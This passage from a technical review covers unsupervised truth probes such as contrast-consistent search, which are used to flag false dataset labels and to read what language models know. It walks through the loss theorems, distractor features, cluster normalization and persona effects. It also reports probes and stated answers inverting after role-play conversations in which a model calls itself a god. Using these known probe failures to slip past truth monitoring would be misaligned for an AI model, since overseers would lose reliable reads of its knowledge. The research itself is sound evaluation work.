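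The rate at which a probe agrees with the labels is not enough to determine how many labels are false. Agreement of 67% could come from a 71%-accurate probe with 10% false labels or from a 90%-accurate probe with 29% false labels. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that at least three sources of answers are enough to estimate each one's accuracy, provided that their errors are independent given the true answer and most of the sources beat chance. The second condition is needed because, without labels, the data would look the same if every source were reversed. A developer would struggle to find three sources with independent errors, since two annotators often share misconceptions and two probes on the same model share the gaps in its knowledge.

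### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models published between 2019 and 2021, all far weaker than today's. The ten datasets covered tasks such as sentiment, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense, with up to 1,000 questions from each. They trained the probe on 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest, using about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They repeated the training ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss.

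The researchers compared the probe with the model's stated answer, the one it gave the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated the stated answers by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. They also trained logistic regression on the correct labels to estimate the best a linear probe could do.

| Model | Stated answer, calibrated | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
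|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the stated answers by 4 points on average, but by less than 2 points without T5. The comparison also depends on calibration, since the uncalibrated stated answers averaged only 62.8%. CCS had a clearer advantage in stability, because its accuracy varied about half as much across prompt wordings. The supervised probe beat CCS by 12.5 points, so the activations held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find.

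For checking labels, it matters more whether a probe still works when the model's stated answers are unreliable. Burns and colleagues tried to create this situation by putting absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most of the models were unaffected. But in UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, the accuracy of the stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

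A series of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the stated answers may have become less accurate because the text was unusual, rather than because the models were imitating falsehoods. The robustness of CCS also depends on where the probe reads the activations. In UnifiedQA, CCS was robust in the encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the stated answers. A probe close to the output may therefore lose accuracy when the output does.

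Burns and colleagues also tested CCS on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They placed "positive" or "negative" in the middle of each prompt about a product review and took the activations from the end, where the model's output should carry little information about the answer. CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for an answer computed from the output at that position. Classifying sentiment is easy, but the gap shows that CCS can find information that the output at the same position doesn't provide.

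The probes also worked across tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This suggests that the models represent correct answers similarly across different tasks. However, the researchers used each test set's labels to choose which end of the direction to count as true, so a probe that reversed true and false on a new dataset would still have counted as a success. A developer who reuses a probe on a new dataset should check again which end means true.

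### A simpler variant

Burns and colleagues also describe a method that uses neither loss. After the mean subtraction, the developer subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations in each pair. The top principal component of these differences is the direction along which they vary most, and a standard calculation finds it without random starting weights. The method answers "yes" for pairs on one side of zero along this direction and "no" for the others. As with CCS, the developer still has to work out which side is which. This method averaged 70.1% on the same five models, about a point below CCS.

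Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why such different procedures give similar results. Let X be the position of the "Yes" text along a direction and Y that of the "No" text. Both average zero after the mean subtraction, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confident scores. The last term adds to the variance when the halves of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistent scores. If the halves are at 2 and −2 in some pairs and at −2 and 2 in an equal number of others, the variance is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. If they are at 2 and 2 in half the pairs and at −2 and −2 in the rest, it is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

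The variant can fail where CCS succeeds. Schouten and Bloem compared the two in Llama 2 7B and found similar accuracy on most datasets when they took the activations at the answer. At the full stop after the answer, the top principal component was only 51% accurate on statements about cities, compared with 98% for CCS. It was also close to chance on number comparisons and Amazon reviews. The truth direction was still present in lower-ranked components. The second was 97% accurate on cities, and the fourth was 94% accurate on number comparisons.

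Schouten and Bloem avoid this by keeping only the last term of the formula, −2E(XY), and finding the direction that makes it largest. That direction separates the halves of each pair, and variation that the halves share does not raise its score. Its accuracy at the full stop was 99% on cities and 93% on both number comparisons and Amazon reviews, about the same as CCS.

This version also gives the same answer every time, whereas CCS can depend heavily on its starting weights. On a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of 30 CCS runs with different random starting weights ranged from 49% to 90%. The calculation also ranks the other directions by how strongly they separate the pairs. On the datasets where CCS was unstable, no direction separated the pairs clearly more strongly than the rest, so the two halves of each pair probably differed in more than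 their truth.

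## Do unsupervised probes find truth or whatever feature is most prominent?

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the two answers to a question. A probe that tracks truth can achieve a low loss, but so can other probes. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to fit this pattern, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not justify that expectation.

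### Any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss

Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning an animal. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. Now imagine a probe that scores the "Yes" text of each pair at h and the "No" text at 1 − h. Its consistency loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

The probe's confidence loss, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0, because h is either 0 or 1 and one of the two scores is therefore 0. The averaged answer is ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss while answering "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

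| Question | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

A perfect truth probe would also have a loss of 0 on these four questions, so nobody could use the loss to tell the two probes apart.

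A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them. Farquhar and colleagues cover this case with another theorem, which uses the symmetric confidence loss. It states that any probe can become a probe for any other yes-or-no property without a change in its loss. To prove it, find each question where the probe's answer differs from the chosen property and replace both scores p with 1 − p. Three things follow:

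- The consistency loss equals (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². After the replacement it is (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)², which is the same number.
- The symmetric confidence loss squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement only reorders those four numbers.
- The averaged answer changes from p(yes) to 1 − p(yes), so the probe's answer to that question reverses.

Suppose a probe scores "Can penguins fly? Yes" at 0.2 and "Can penguins fly? No" at 0.7. Its consistency loss is 0.01, its symmetric confidence loss is 0.04, and its averaged "yes" score is 0.25. Replacing each score with one minus that score gives 0.8 and 0.3, which leaves both losses unchanged but raises the averaged "yes" score to 0.75. Reversing all of a probe's weights does this to every question at once, so CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true". The theorem shows that the scores can also be flipped on any subset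 of the questions without changing the losses.

### Can a linear probe express such a property?

The theorems concern assignments of scores to texts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to produce a given assignment from the activations, and that training may not find a probe that produces it even if one exists. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues see no robust argument that any of these leads to a probe that tracks truth.

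Linear probes do face an obstacle here. Both halves of a pair mention the same animal, so an activation that records the animal affects both halves equally. A probe that used this activation would give the halves similar scores, which is inconsistent unless both are near 0.5. To get a low loss, the probe needs to give high scores to animal questions ending in "Yes" and to other questions ending in "No", and low scores to the rest. This is an exclusive or: the score is high when exactly one of "mentions an animal" and "ends in No" is true.

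A linear probe can't compute the exclusive or of two conditions from a separate activation for each. Suppose each activation is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the probe has weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b. The scores should be high when exactly one condition holds, and those two scores are w₁ + b and w₂ + b. They should be low when both or neither hold, and those two scores are w₁ + w₂ + b and b. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so the first two scores can't both be higher than the last two. The probe can succeed only if the model has already computed the exclusive or and represents it along its own direction.

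Researchers disagreed about whether models represent the exclusive or of arbitrary pairs of properties. Doing so seems wasteful, since 100 properties form 4,950 pairs and most of the combinations have no obvious use. It would also make ordinary probes fail more often than they do. Suppose a model represented a property A and the exclusive or of A and B equally strongly. If all the training texts lacked B, the two would always match, so a probe would use both. In texts that have B, the exclusive or is the opposite of A, so the two signals would cancel and the probe could only guess. Yet Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on number comparisons also worked well on Spanish vocabulary.

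However, Laurito and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, found directions for the exclusive or of any two features. The observations are compatible if models represent these combinations more weakly than the properties themselves. The combinations would then have little effect on an ordinary supervised probe. They affect CCS more because subtracting the mean removes the effect of the last word, and properties shared by both halves of a contrast pair don't separate the halves. This leaves mostly combinations, so CCS can find even a weakly represented one.

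Truth is itself one of these combinations. A text such as "Can penguins fly? No" is true when either the right answer is "yes" or the text ends in "No", but not both. A developer therefore can't fix CCS by removing every exclusive or that involves the last word, because that would also remove truth.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They put each review in a pair of texts, one ending by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". In the altered version, they added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the rest. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

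On the ordinary texts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods classified sentiment well. One used the top principal component of the pair differences, and the other, k-means, sorted the differences into two groups of nearby points. With the added words, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The principal component and k-means instead separated texts with "Banana" from texts with "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS did so perfectly from many starting points but not from others. A plot of the activations still showed a division by sentiment, but it was less prominent than the division by random word.

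The effect varied across models and datasets. On questions about encyclopedia topics, the most prominent division in Chinchilla's activations still matched the right answer, and CCS sometimes found that division and sometimes found the random word instead. A version of Google's T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, though CCS still picked them up in some runs. In the original T5, every unsupervised method was near chance on the topic questions, although logistic regression with labels solved them, which shows that the answer was present in the activations.

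The word "Banana" was added deliberately, but a dataset may also contain differences that nobody has noticed, such as two annotators' different writing styles. Farquhar and colleagues also replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the unsupervised probes often learned her opinion.

A developer can detect the most obvious failures by comparing the probe's answers with the dataset's labels. A probe that tracks whether a random word is present will agree with the labels on about half the questions, whichever of its two outputs the developer calls "true". If most of the labels are right, a truth probe should agree with them far more often. This comparison won't detect a probe that tracks something correlated with truth, such as what most people believe.

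### How much does the consistency condition contribute?

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS and the principal component method question by question. If their errors were independent, two methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions. In every case tested, the two methods agreed more often than they would have with independent errors. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition contributes little to CCS's results, because they regard the principal component method as ignoring consistency. Scott Emmons had made a similar point earlier in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he observed that the principal component was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' own experiments, which suggests that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs.

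The agreement is good evidence that the methods usually find the same feature. It is weaker evidence that consistency is irrelevant, because Laurito and colleagues' variance formula shows that the principal component method also favours consistent scores. Whether or not consistency matters, both methods favour directions that strongly separate the two halves, and truth may not be the feature that separates them most strongly.

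The CCS loss doesn't identify a unique probe, even among accurate ones. Farquhar and colleagues report that in 2023 Fabien Roger constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. If such probes disagree on hard questions, a developer can't use the loss to decide which probe's flags to trust.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. They argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. A popular misconception can follow the same logical rules as a fact. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also reject "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" and accept "Sydney is the capital or cats are mammals". Adding more logical rules to the loss would stop the probe from learning features like "Banana", but it wouldn't rule out a coherent set of false beliefs.

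### Could a developer list the candidates?

Burns had proposed a way around this problem in a 2022 essay he describes as mainly conceptual, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Farquhar and colleagues summarize his view as being that a model may have several features that behave like truth, but there should be few enough to list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge.

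Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could add a candidate to the list. Neither side has counted the candidates in a real model.

For checking labels, the length of the list of candidates matters less than whether the developer has the right questions to test them. A candidate unrelated to truth would match at least 17 of 20 verified answers only about once in 400 tries, even if the developer could reverse its scores, so 20 verified answers would eliminate most of these candidates. But a candidate that tracks common belief would pass unless some of the verified questions involve common misconceptions. Someone has to know the answers to those questions, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

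### Removing prominent features before training

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distracting features before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, works in three steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar, using an algorithm that also decides how many groups there are.
3. Within each group, standardize the activations of the "positive" texts and of the "negative" texts separately, which includes subtracting the mean of each. Then train CCS or another unsupervised probe as usual.

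Suppose one activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. A second is 3 for texts that end in "positive" and "Banana" or in "negative" and "Shed", and −3 for the other combinations. Across the whole dataset, the "positive" texts average 0 on the second activation, so subtracting their mean leaves it unchanged, and its variance of 9 is much larger than truth's variance of 1. But within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text is at 3 and every "negative" text is at −3, so subtracting the mean for each label within the group removes the second activation. The truth activation remains because each group contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

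The first step averages the two halves of each pair, which keeps the algorithm from grouping the pairs by truth. One half is true and the other false, so their truth activations of 1 and −1 cancel, while the random word's effect remains. The method assumes that the average contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

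They tested the method on film reviews with random words added, using Mistral-7B, an open model from a French company.

| Method | Ordinary mean subtraction | Cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Top principal component | 51% | 81% |

Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, cluster normalization raised CCS from 56% to 77% but the principal component only from 68% to 69%. The distractions did less damage in these experiments than in Farquhar and colleagues' work, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce one of the earlier results on any of three models.

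Cluster normalization also didn't make the probes less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On claims that included many common misconceptions, the principal component was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt told the model to avoid popular myths. Normalization changed neither figure, because each prompt's wording was the same for every question and there were no groups to separate.

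### Tests with more realistic distractions

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on distractions more like those in real datasets. The methods included CCS, the top principal component, and a probe trained on labelled number comparisons and then applied to the harder tasks. The paper also tested prompting methods, which use the model's stated answers. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, repeatedly uses the model's own answers as examples in the next round of prompts.

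The failures below occurred even though the researchers gave the unsupervised probes some help. They picked the layer where CCS worked best on unaltered maths problems, and they used the test labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

The maths problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. For each problem, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then added a feature to one of the two solutions at random:

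- A sentence reporting that a professor had given the same answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.
- Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- A change of tense left most methods within 2 points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does more harm because it is more prominent to the model. The explanation fits the other experiments, but it would be stronger with a separate measure of prominence, such as how much of the variation between the halves each feature accounts for. Without one, the size of the drop is both the evidence for prominence and the thing prominence is supposed to explain.

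Cluster normalization did not appreciably help CCS or the principal component when the distracting feature was the professor's opinion. One possible reason is that a word like "Banana" splits the texts into two obvious groups, whereas detecting whether the professor agrees with a solution requires comparing two parts of the text. The clustering algorithm may not find groups that match the professor's agreement or disagreement.

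Other datasets contained competing features from the start. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. Every method's predictions mostly matched political leaning when the question was whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But when the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning more closely than correctness. The probe trained on number comparisons failed too, so clean labels from an easy task did not prevent the problem.

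Political claims are hard to fact-check, and the probe may have failed partly because the model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not know whether many of them were true. But if a developer used such a probe to check a fact-checking dataset, the flags would depend on the politics of each statement, and a reviewer who trusted them would spend most of their effort on one side's statements.

Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a dataset of news-site comments. When they asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Asking a clear question in the prompt didn't determine which feature the probe found.

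### Ensembles and mixed training

To make the probes more reliable, Canavan and colleagues tried combining the scores of 128 or 256 of them in an ensemble. The probes are either random directions or principal components, and the hope is that some of them track truth even if the top one doesn't. In one version, probes are added one at a time, and each new probe counts positively if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half the examples and negatively otherwise. This favours whatever feature many of the probes share, which may not be truth.

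Another version gives more weight to probes that do well on labelled number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one with an AUROC of 0.5.

Mixed training instead fits a single probe by minimizing a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the target questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. The CCS loss should find features that matter in the target dataset, and the labelled comparisons should rule out the ones unrelated to truth.

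These methods sometimes did better than the simpler ones, but none did so reliably. Ensembles of principal components avoided the political feature in LIAR but not toxicity in Civil Comments. Their success on LIAR suggests that truth was present in the lower-ranked components, as Schouten and Bloem found for simple statements about cities. A developer still needs a way to tell when the ensemble has given those components enough weight.

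### Questions without a right answer

Some datasets mix factual questions with questions of opinion, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally, a probe would give answers to the opinion questions intermediate scores, so that a developer could set them aside. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes do this in Llama 3.1 70B by mixing solutions to GSM8K problems with liberal and conservative political claims.

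They measured relative confidence as the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions, with both kinds of text weighted equally:

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all)

If the maths scores are split evenly between 1 and −1 and all the political scores are 0, the result is 1. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 0.5. If nearly all the maths scores are at one end and nearly all the political scores are at the other, it is close to 0.

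Several methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but every unsupervised method and every method that used labelled easy tasks had a relative confidence below 0.6. They were about as confident about political opinions as about arithmetic, or more so. A supervised probe trained to score political claims at 0.5 did much better, so the activations contained the distinction between arithmetic and political opinions.

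In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues explain some of the failures. Some unsupervised methods had learned to tell maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal answers as correct. The mixture is artificial, as they acknowledge, and maths and politics contrast unusually sharply. But a dataset drawn from several sources could contain similar divisions, and a probe that separated the sources would flag most of the labels from one of them.

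### Why mostly correct labels make truth harder to find

Subtracting the mean weakens the signal for truth when one answer is usually right. This applies to finding false labels, because most labels in a dataset worth cleaning are right. Suppose the developer makes two texts from each question and its label, adding "This label is right" to one and "This label is wrong" to the other. In a toy model, let one activation be a for a true text and −a for a false one, and let π be the share of labels that are right.

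The texts ending in "right" are true for a share π of the questions, so their average is

πa − (1 − π)a = (2π − 1)a

After subtracting this average, the true ones are at 2(1 − π)a and the false ones at −2πa. Their variance is

π[2(1 − π)a]² + (1 − π)[2πa]² = 4π(1 − π)a²

In the texts ending in "wrong", the signs are reversed but the variance is the same. Now suppose the activations also contain a rival feature that separates the halves and splits the dataset evenly, as "Banana" and "Shed" did. If this feature moves the activations by r in either direction, its variance is r², and subtracting the mean doesn't reduce it. Its variance equals that of truth when r = 2a√(π(1 − π)).

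| Share of labels that are right | Variance left for truth | Size of a rival that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00a² | 1.00a |
| 80% | 0.64a² | 0.80a |
| 90% | 0.36a² | 0.60a |
| 95% | 0.19a² | 0.44a |
| 99% | 0.04a² | 0.20a |

When 95% of the labels are right, a rival feature less than half the size of truth can match its variance, and the principal component method will choose any rival larger than that. CCS doesn't maximize variance directly, but it tends to favour the same directions. The probe is therefore more likely to find a feature other than truth when the dataset has fewer false labels.

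Canavan and colleagues' results only partly support this model. The team trained probes on GSM8K solutions and varied the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and the principal component did significantly worse than on a balanced set, as the formula predicts. The formula is symmetric, so it also predicts failure when every solution is incorrect, but in that case the probes did at least as well as on a balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

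The toy model may fail here because it treats all false claims alike. Some wrong solutions contain an obvious error and others a subtle one. If half of them were at −1.5a along the truth direction and half at −0.5a, their average would be −a, and subtracting it would leave a variance of 0.25a² along that direction, even with no correct solutions in the set. Correct solutions may vary less along it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, truth is harder to find in a dataset with mostly correct labels than in one with mostly wrong labels.

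Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on sequences of ten computer commands to tell ordinary system administration from attempts to install malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons doesn't learn from these sequences, so the imbalance can't affect it. It reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8B model. Performance was low even on the balanced set, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to prominent features such as the length of the answer.

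### Pairing the question's own answers

The imbalance comes from asking whether each label is right. Rewriting each label as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", creates the same imbalance, because the answer is "yes" whenever the label is right. If the dataset already consists of yes-or-no questions, the developer can avoid this by pairing each question's two answers, as in "Can penguins fly? Yes" and "Can penguins fly? No". The balance then depends on how often "yes" is the right answer, not on how often the annotators were right. If "yes" is right for half the questions, truth keeps its full variance of a², even if 95% of the labels are correct.

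For questions with other kinds of answers, the developer can put the label and an alternative answer in random order and ask whether the first is more correct than the second. The random order makes the claim true about half the time. Canavan and colleagues used this format in their experiments with added features, but they didn't test whether it fixes imbalance, and their pairs always contained one correct solution. If the label and the alternative are both wrong, the comparison may have no clear answer.

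The alternatives should also resemble the labels in style. If annotators wrote the labels and a program generated the alternatives, the probe could learn to recognize the annotators' writing. With 95% of the labels right, that probe would appear about 95% accurate and would accept every false label as true. Canavan and colleagues avoided this difference on GSM8K by using model-written solutions for both the correct and the incorrect answers.

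## Whose belief does a truth probe read?

Few real datasets contain a distraction as obvious as a random "Banana", but almost all contain the opinions of the people who wrote them. A language model often represents those opinions, and a probe can detect them instead of the truth.

### Why a model represents other people's beliefs

A model trained on internet text has to predict what many different people will write. Suppose a post begins "NASA's pictures of a round Earth are". On an astronomy forum the next word might be "beautiful", but on a flat-earth forum "fake" is more likely. A model that represented only the shape of the Earth would predict the flat-earth forum badly, so training rewards it for also representing what the writer believes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that language models infer and simulate personas. A simulated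 character is a speaker or persona whose views the model represents to predict what comes next.

A model's activations can contain a character's view and the facts at the same time. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who gave models short stories whose main character holds a belief that may be mistaken. Linear probes could accurately recover whether the belief was correct, both from the character's point of view and from that of someone who knows everything in the story.

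CCS cannot distinguish a probe for the truth from a probe for a speaker's beliefs. On the question "Is the Earth flat?", a probe for a flat-earther's beliefs swaps the scores that a truth probe would give to "Yes" and "No", and the loss stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, because a coherent speaker's beliefs pass the same consistency tests as the facts.

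### Alice's opinions

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice's opinion, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. Each text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

In Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS predicted her opinion more consistently than it had predicted the random words. A plot of the activations showed two main groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, with smaller groups inside them for the actual sentiment. Mentioning her opinion once was enough in Chinchilla and in the original T5. In the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it several times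 to get a clear effect.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes could get the same result without representing Alice's opinion, by detecting whether the two sentiment words in the text match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, only the text ending in "positive" contains a match, so a probe that gives matches a high score will always agree with her. Everyone in the prompt is supposed to copy Alice, which makes the matching word the more likely ending, so a probe for likely text would also agree with her.

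The next experiment removed the matching words. Alice now classified short texts by topic, choosing between two options such as "company" and "animal". The prompt began with worked examples in which she answered correctly unless the topic was a company. It also explained that she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. The final text had no answer from her, so the probe could track what she would say only if the model applied that rule. Half of the test texts were about companies.

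Almost half of the 50 CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on the company texts, though they did well on the other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a developer who trained one probe would have had a nearly even chance of getting one that gave Alice's answer on those texts. The top principal component and k-means stayed accurate on the company texts, although a plot showed that the added text had also changed how the activations grouped. The effect did not appear in the instruction-following T5, and CCS in the original T5 mostly learned to distinguish company texts from all the others.

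Word matching can't explain this result, but the result still doesn't show that the probes read a belief. In the prompt, Alice knows that the text is about a company and avoids admitting it. A probe that gives her answer is tracking what she will say, which in this experiment differs from what she believes. The distinction matters little for checking labels, because either kind of probe would fail to flag a false label that suits the speaker.

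### Professor Smith and the wording of the prompt

For a third test, Farquhar and colleagues left out planted opinions and varied the instructions. They used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true or false in three ways:

- a plain prompt with only the question and answer
- the same prompt after an instruction to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths
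- the same instruction, presented as having been given to a "Professor Smith"

The unsupervised probes were inaccurate with the plain prompt and improved with the other two prompts, especially the probes based on the principal component and k-means. The instruction improved accuracy without the professor, so the improvement does not depend on naming a character. The differences between prompts were less systematic in the instruction-following T5, and accuracy on the original T5 mostly stayed near chance. Laurito and colleagues later saw a similar gain in Mistral-7B, a more recent model.

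Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge should not depend on such instructions. But telling the model to read a question literally settles what counts as a true answer, since someone who asks what happens when you break a mirror may want to hear about the superstition. A developer who scores a dataset without such an instruction may get judgements by the standards of ordinary conversation. Nobody has a principled way to choose the prompt that brings out what the model knows.

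### Text that comes before the label

Many datasets put a passage before each question, and the passage can change a probe's score even when it contains no opinion. Schouten and colleagues measured this in Llama 2 and in OLMo, an open model. They scored each claim alone, after a premise that supported or contradicted it, and after an unrelated premise.

A supporting premise raised the score, as it should. But when the probes were trained only on claims without premises, an unrelated premise often moved the score about as far as the relevant one. Even strings of random characters had a similar effect. Training the probes on claims with premises reduced this error but did not remove it.

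They also asked whether a model given a false premise accepts what the text asserts or relies on its own estimate of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions leaned more towards accepting the text than the version without that training. A probe on such a model may therefore give a high score to a false label that follows from a mistake in a dataset passage.

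### Readings that invert during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's scores from one exchange to the next, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. To train the probe, they wrote yes-or-no questions, completed each with both "Yes" and "No", and fitted logistic regression to the model's activations at the answer.

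In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. The probe then scored false answers higher than true ones. It might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training set, labeled by whether they were actually true, and used this more robust probe for the rest of the work.

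They summarized its scores with a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q before the sigmoid, the margin is

margin = Σ [ φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer) ]

with the sum running over all the questions. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe ranks the answers backwards.

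Two conversations produced that reversal. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation. Lampinen and colleagues inserted them as if they had already taken place, then asked their questions at different points. The margin became negative for questions about consciousness or chakras but stayed roughly the same throughout for basic science questions.

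The model's stated answers changed in the same way. Accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% without the conversation to 0% after it, while accuracy on generic facts fell only from 99% to 95%. So the probe gave little warning that the model had started to answer falsely. The consciousness result depends on counting "no" as the factual answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to that objection.

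Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Gemma's own replies to nearly the same questions about consciousness had much the same effect as the inserted ones.
- When the text had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved the margin. A story about a conscious language model moved it somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did.
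- After the chakra conversation, a further exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies brought the margin part of the way back.

Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The quick swings during the argument support this reading, because a lasting change in knowledge would not reverse each time the speaker changes.

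The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, so using a larger model may not solve the problem. CCS did no better than logistic regression. Many CCS runs that were at least 90% accurate on generic questions fell below chance on the same kinds of question in a long conversation. The main evidence comes from one family of models. It also covers only a handful of conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions.

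### Historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie and five types such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they compared two sets of 120 statements, all false by modern standards. The character would have accepted the statements in the first set and rejected those in the second, which covered similar topics. Darwin's first set, for example, includes the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves.

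If a probe reads only truth, having the model play Darwin should affect the scores of both sets equally. If it reads Darwin's beliefs, the scores of statements about the aether should rise towards those of true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. They got the model to play the characters in several ways, including describing the character in a prompt and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 300 answers written in the character's voice.

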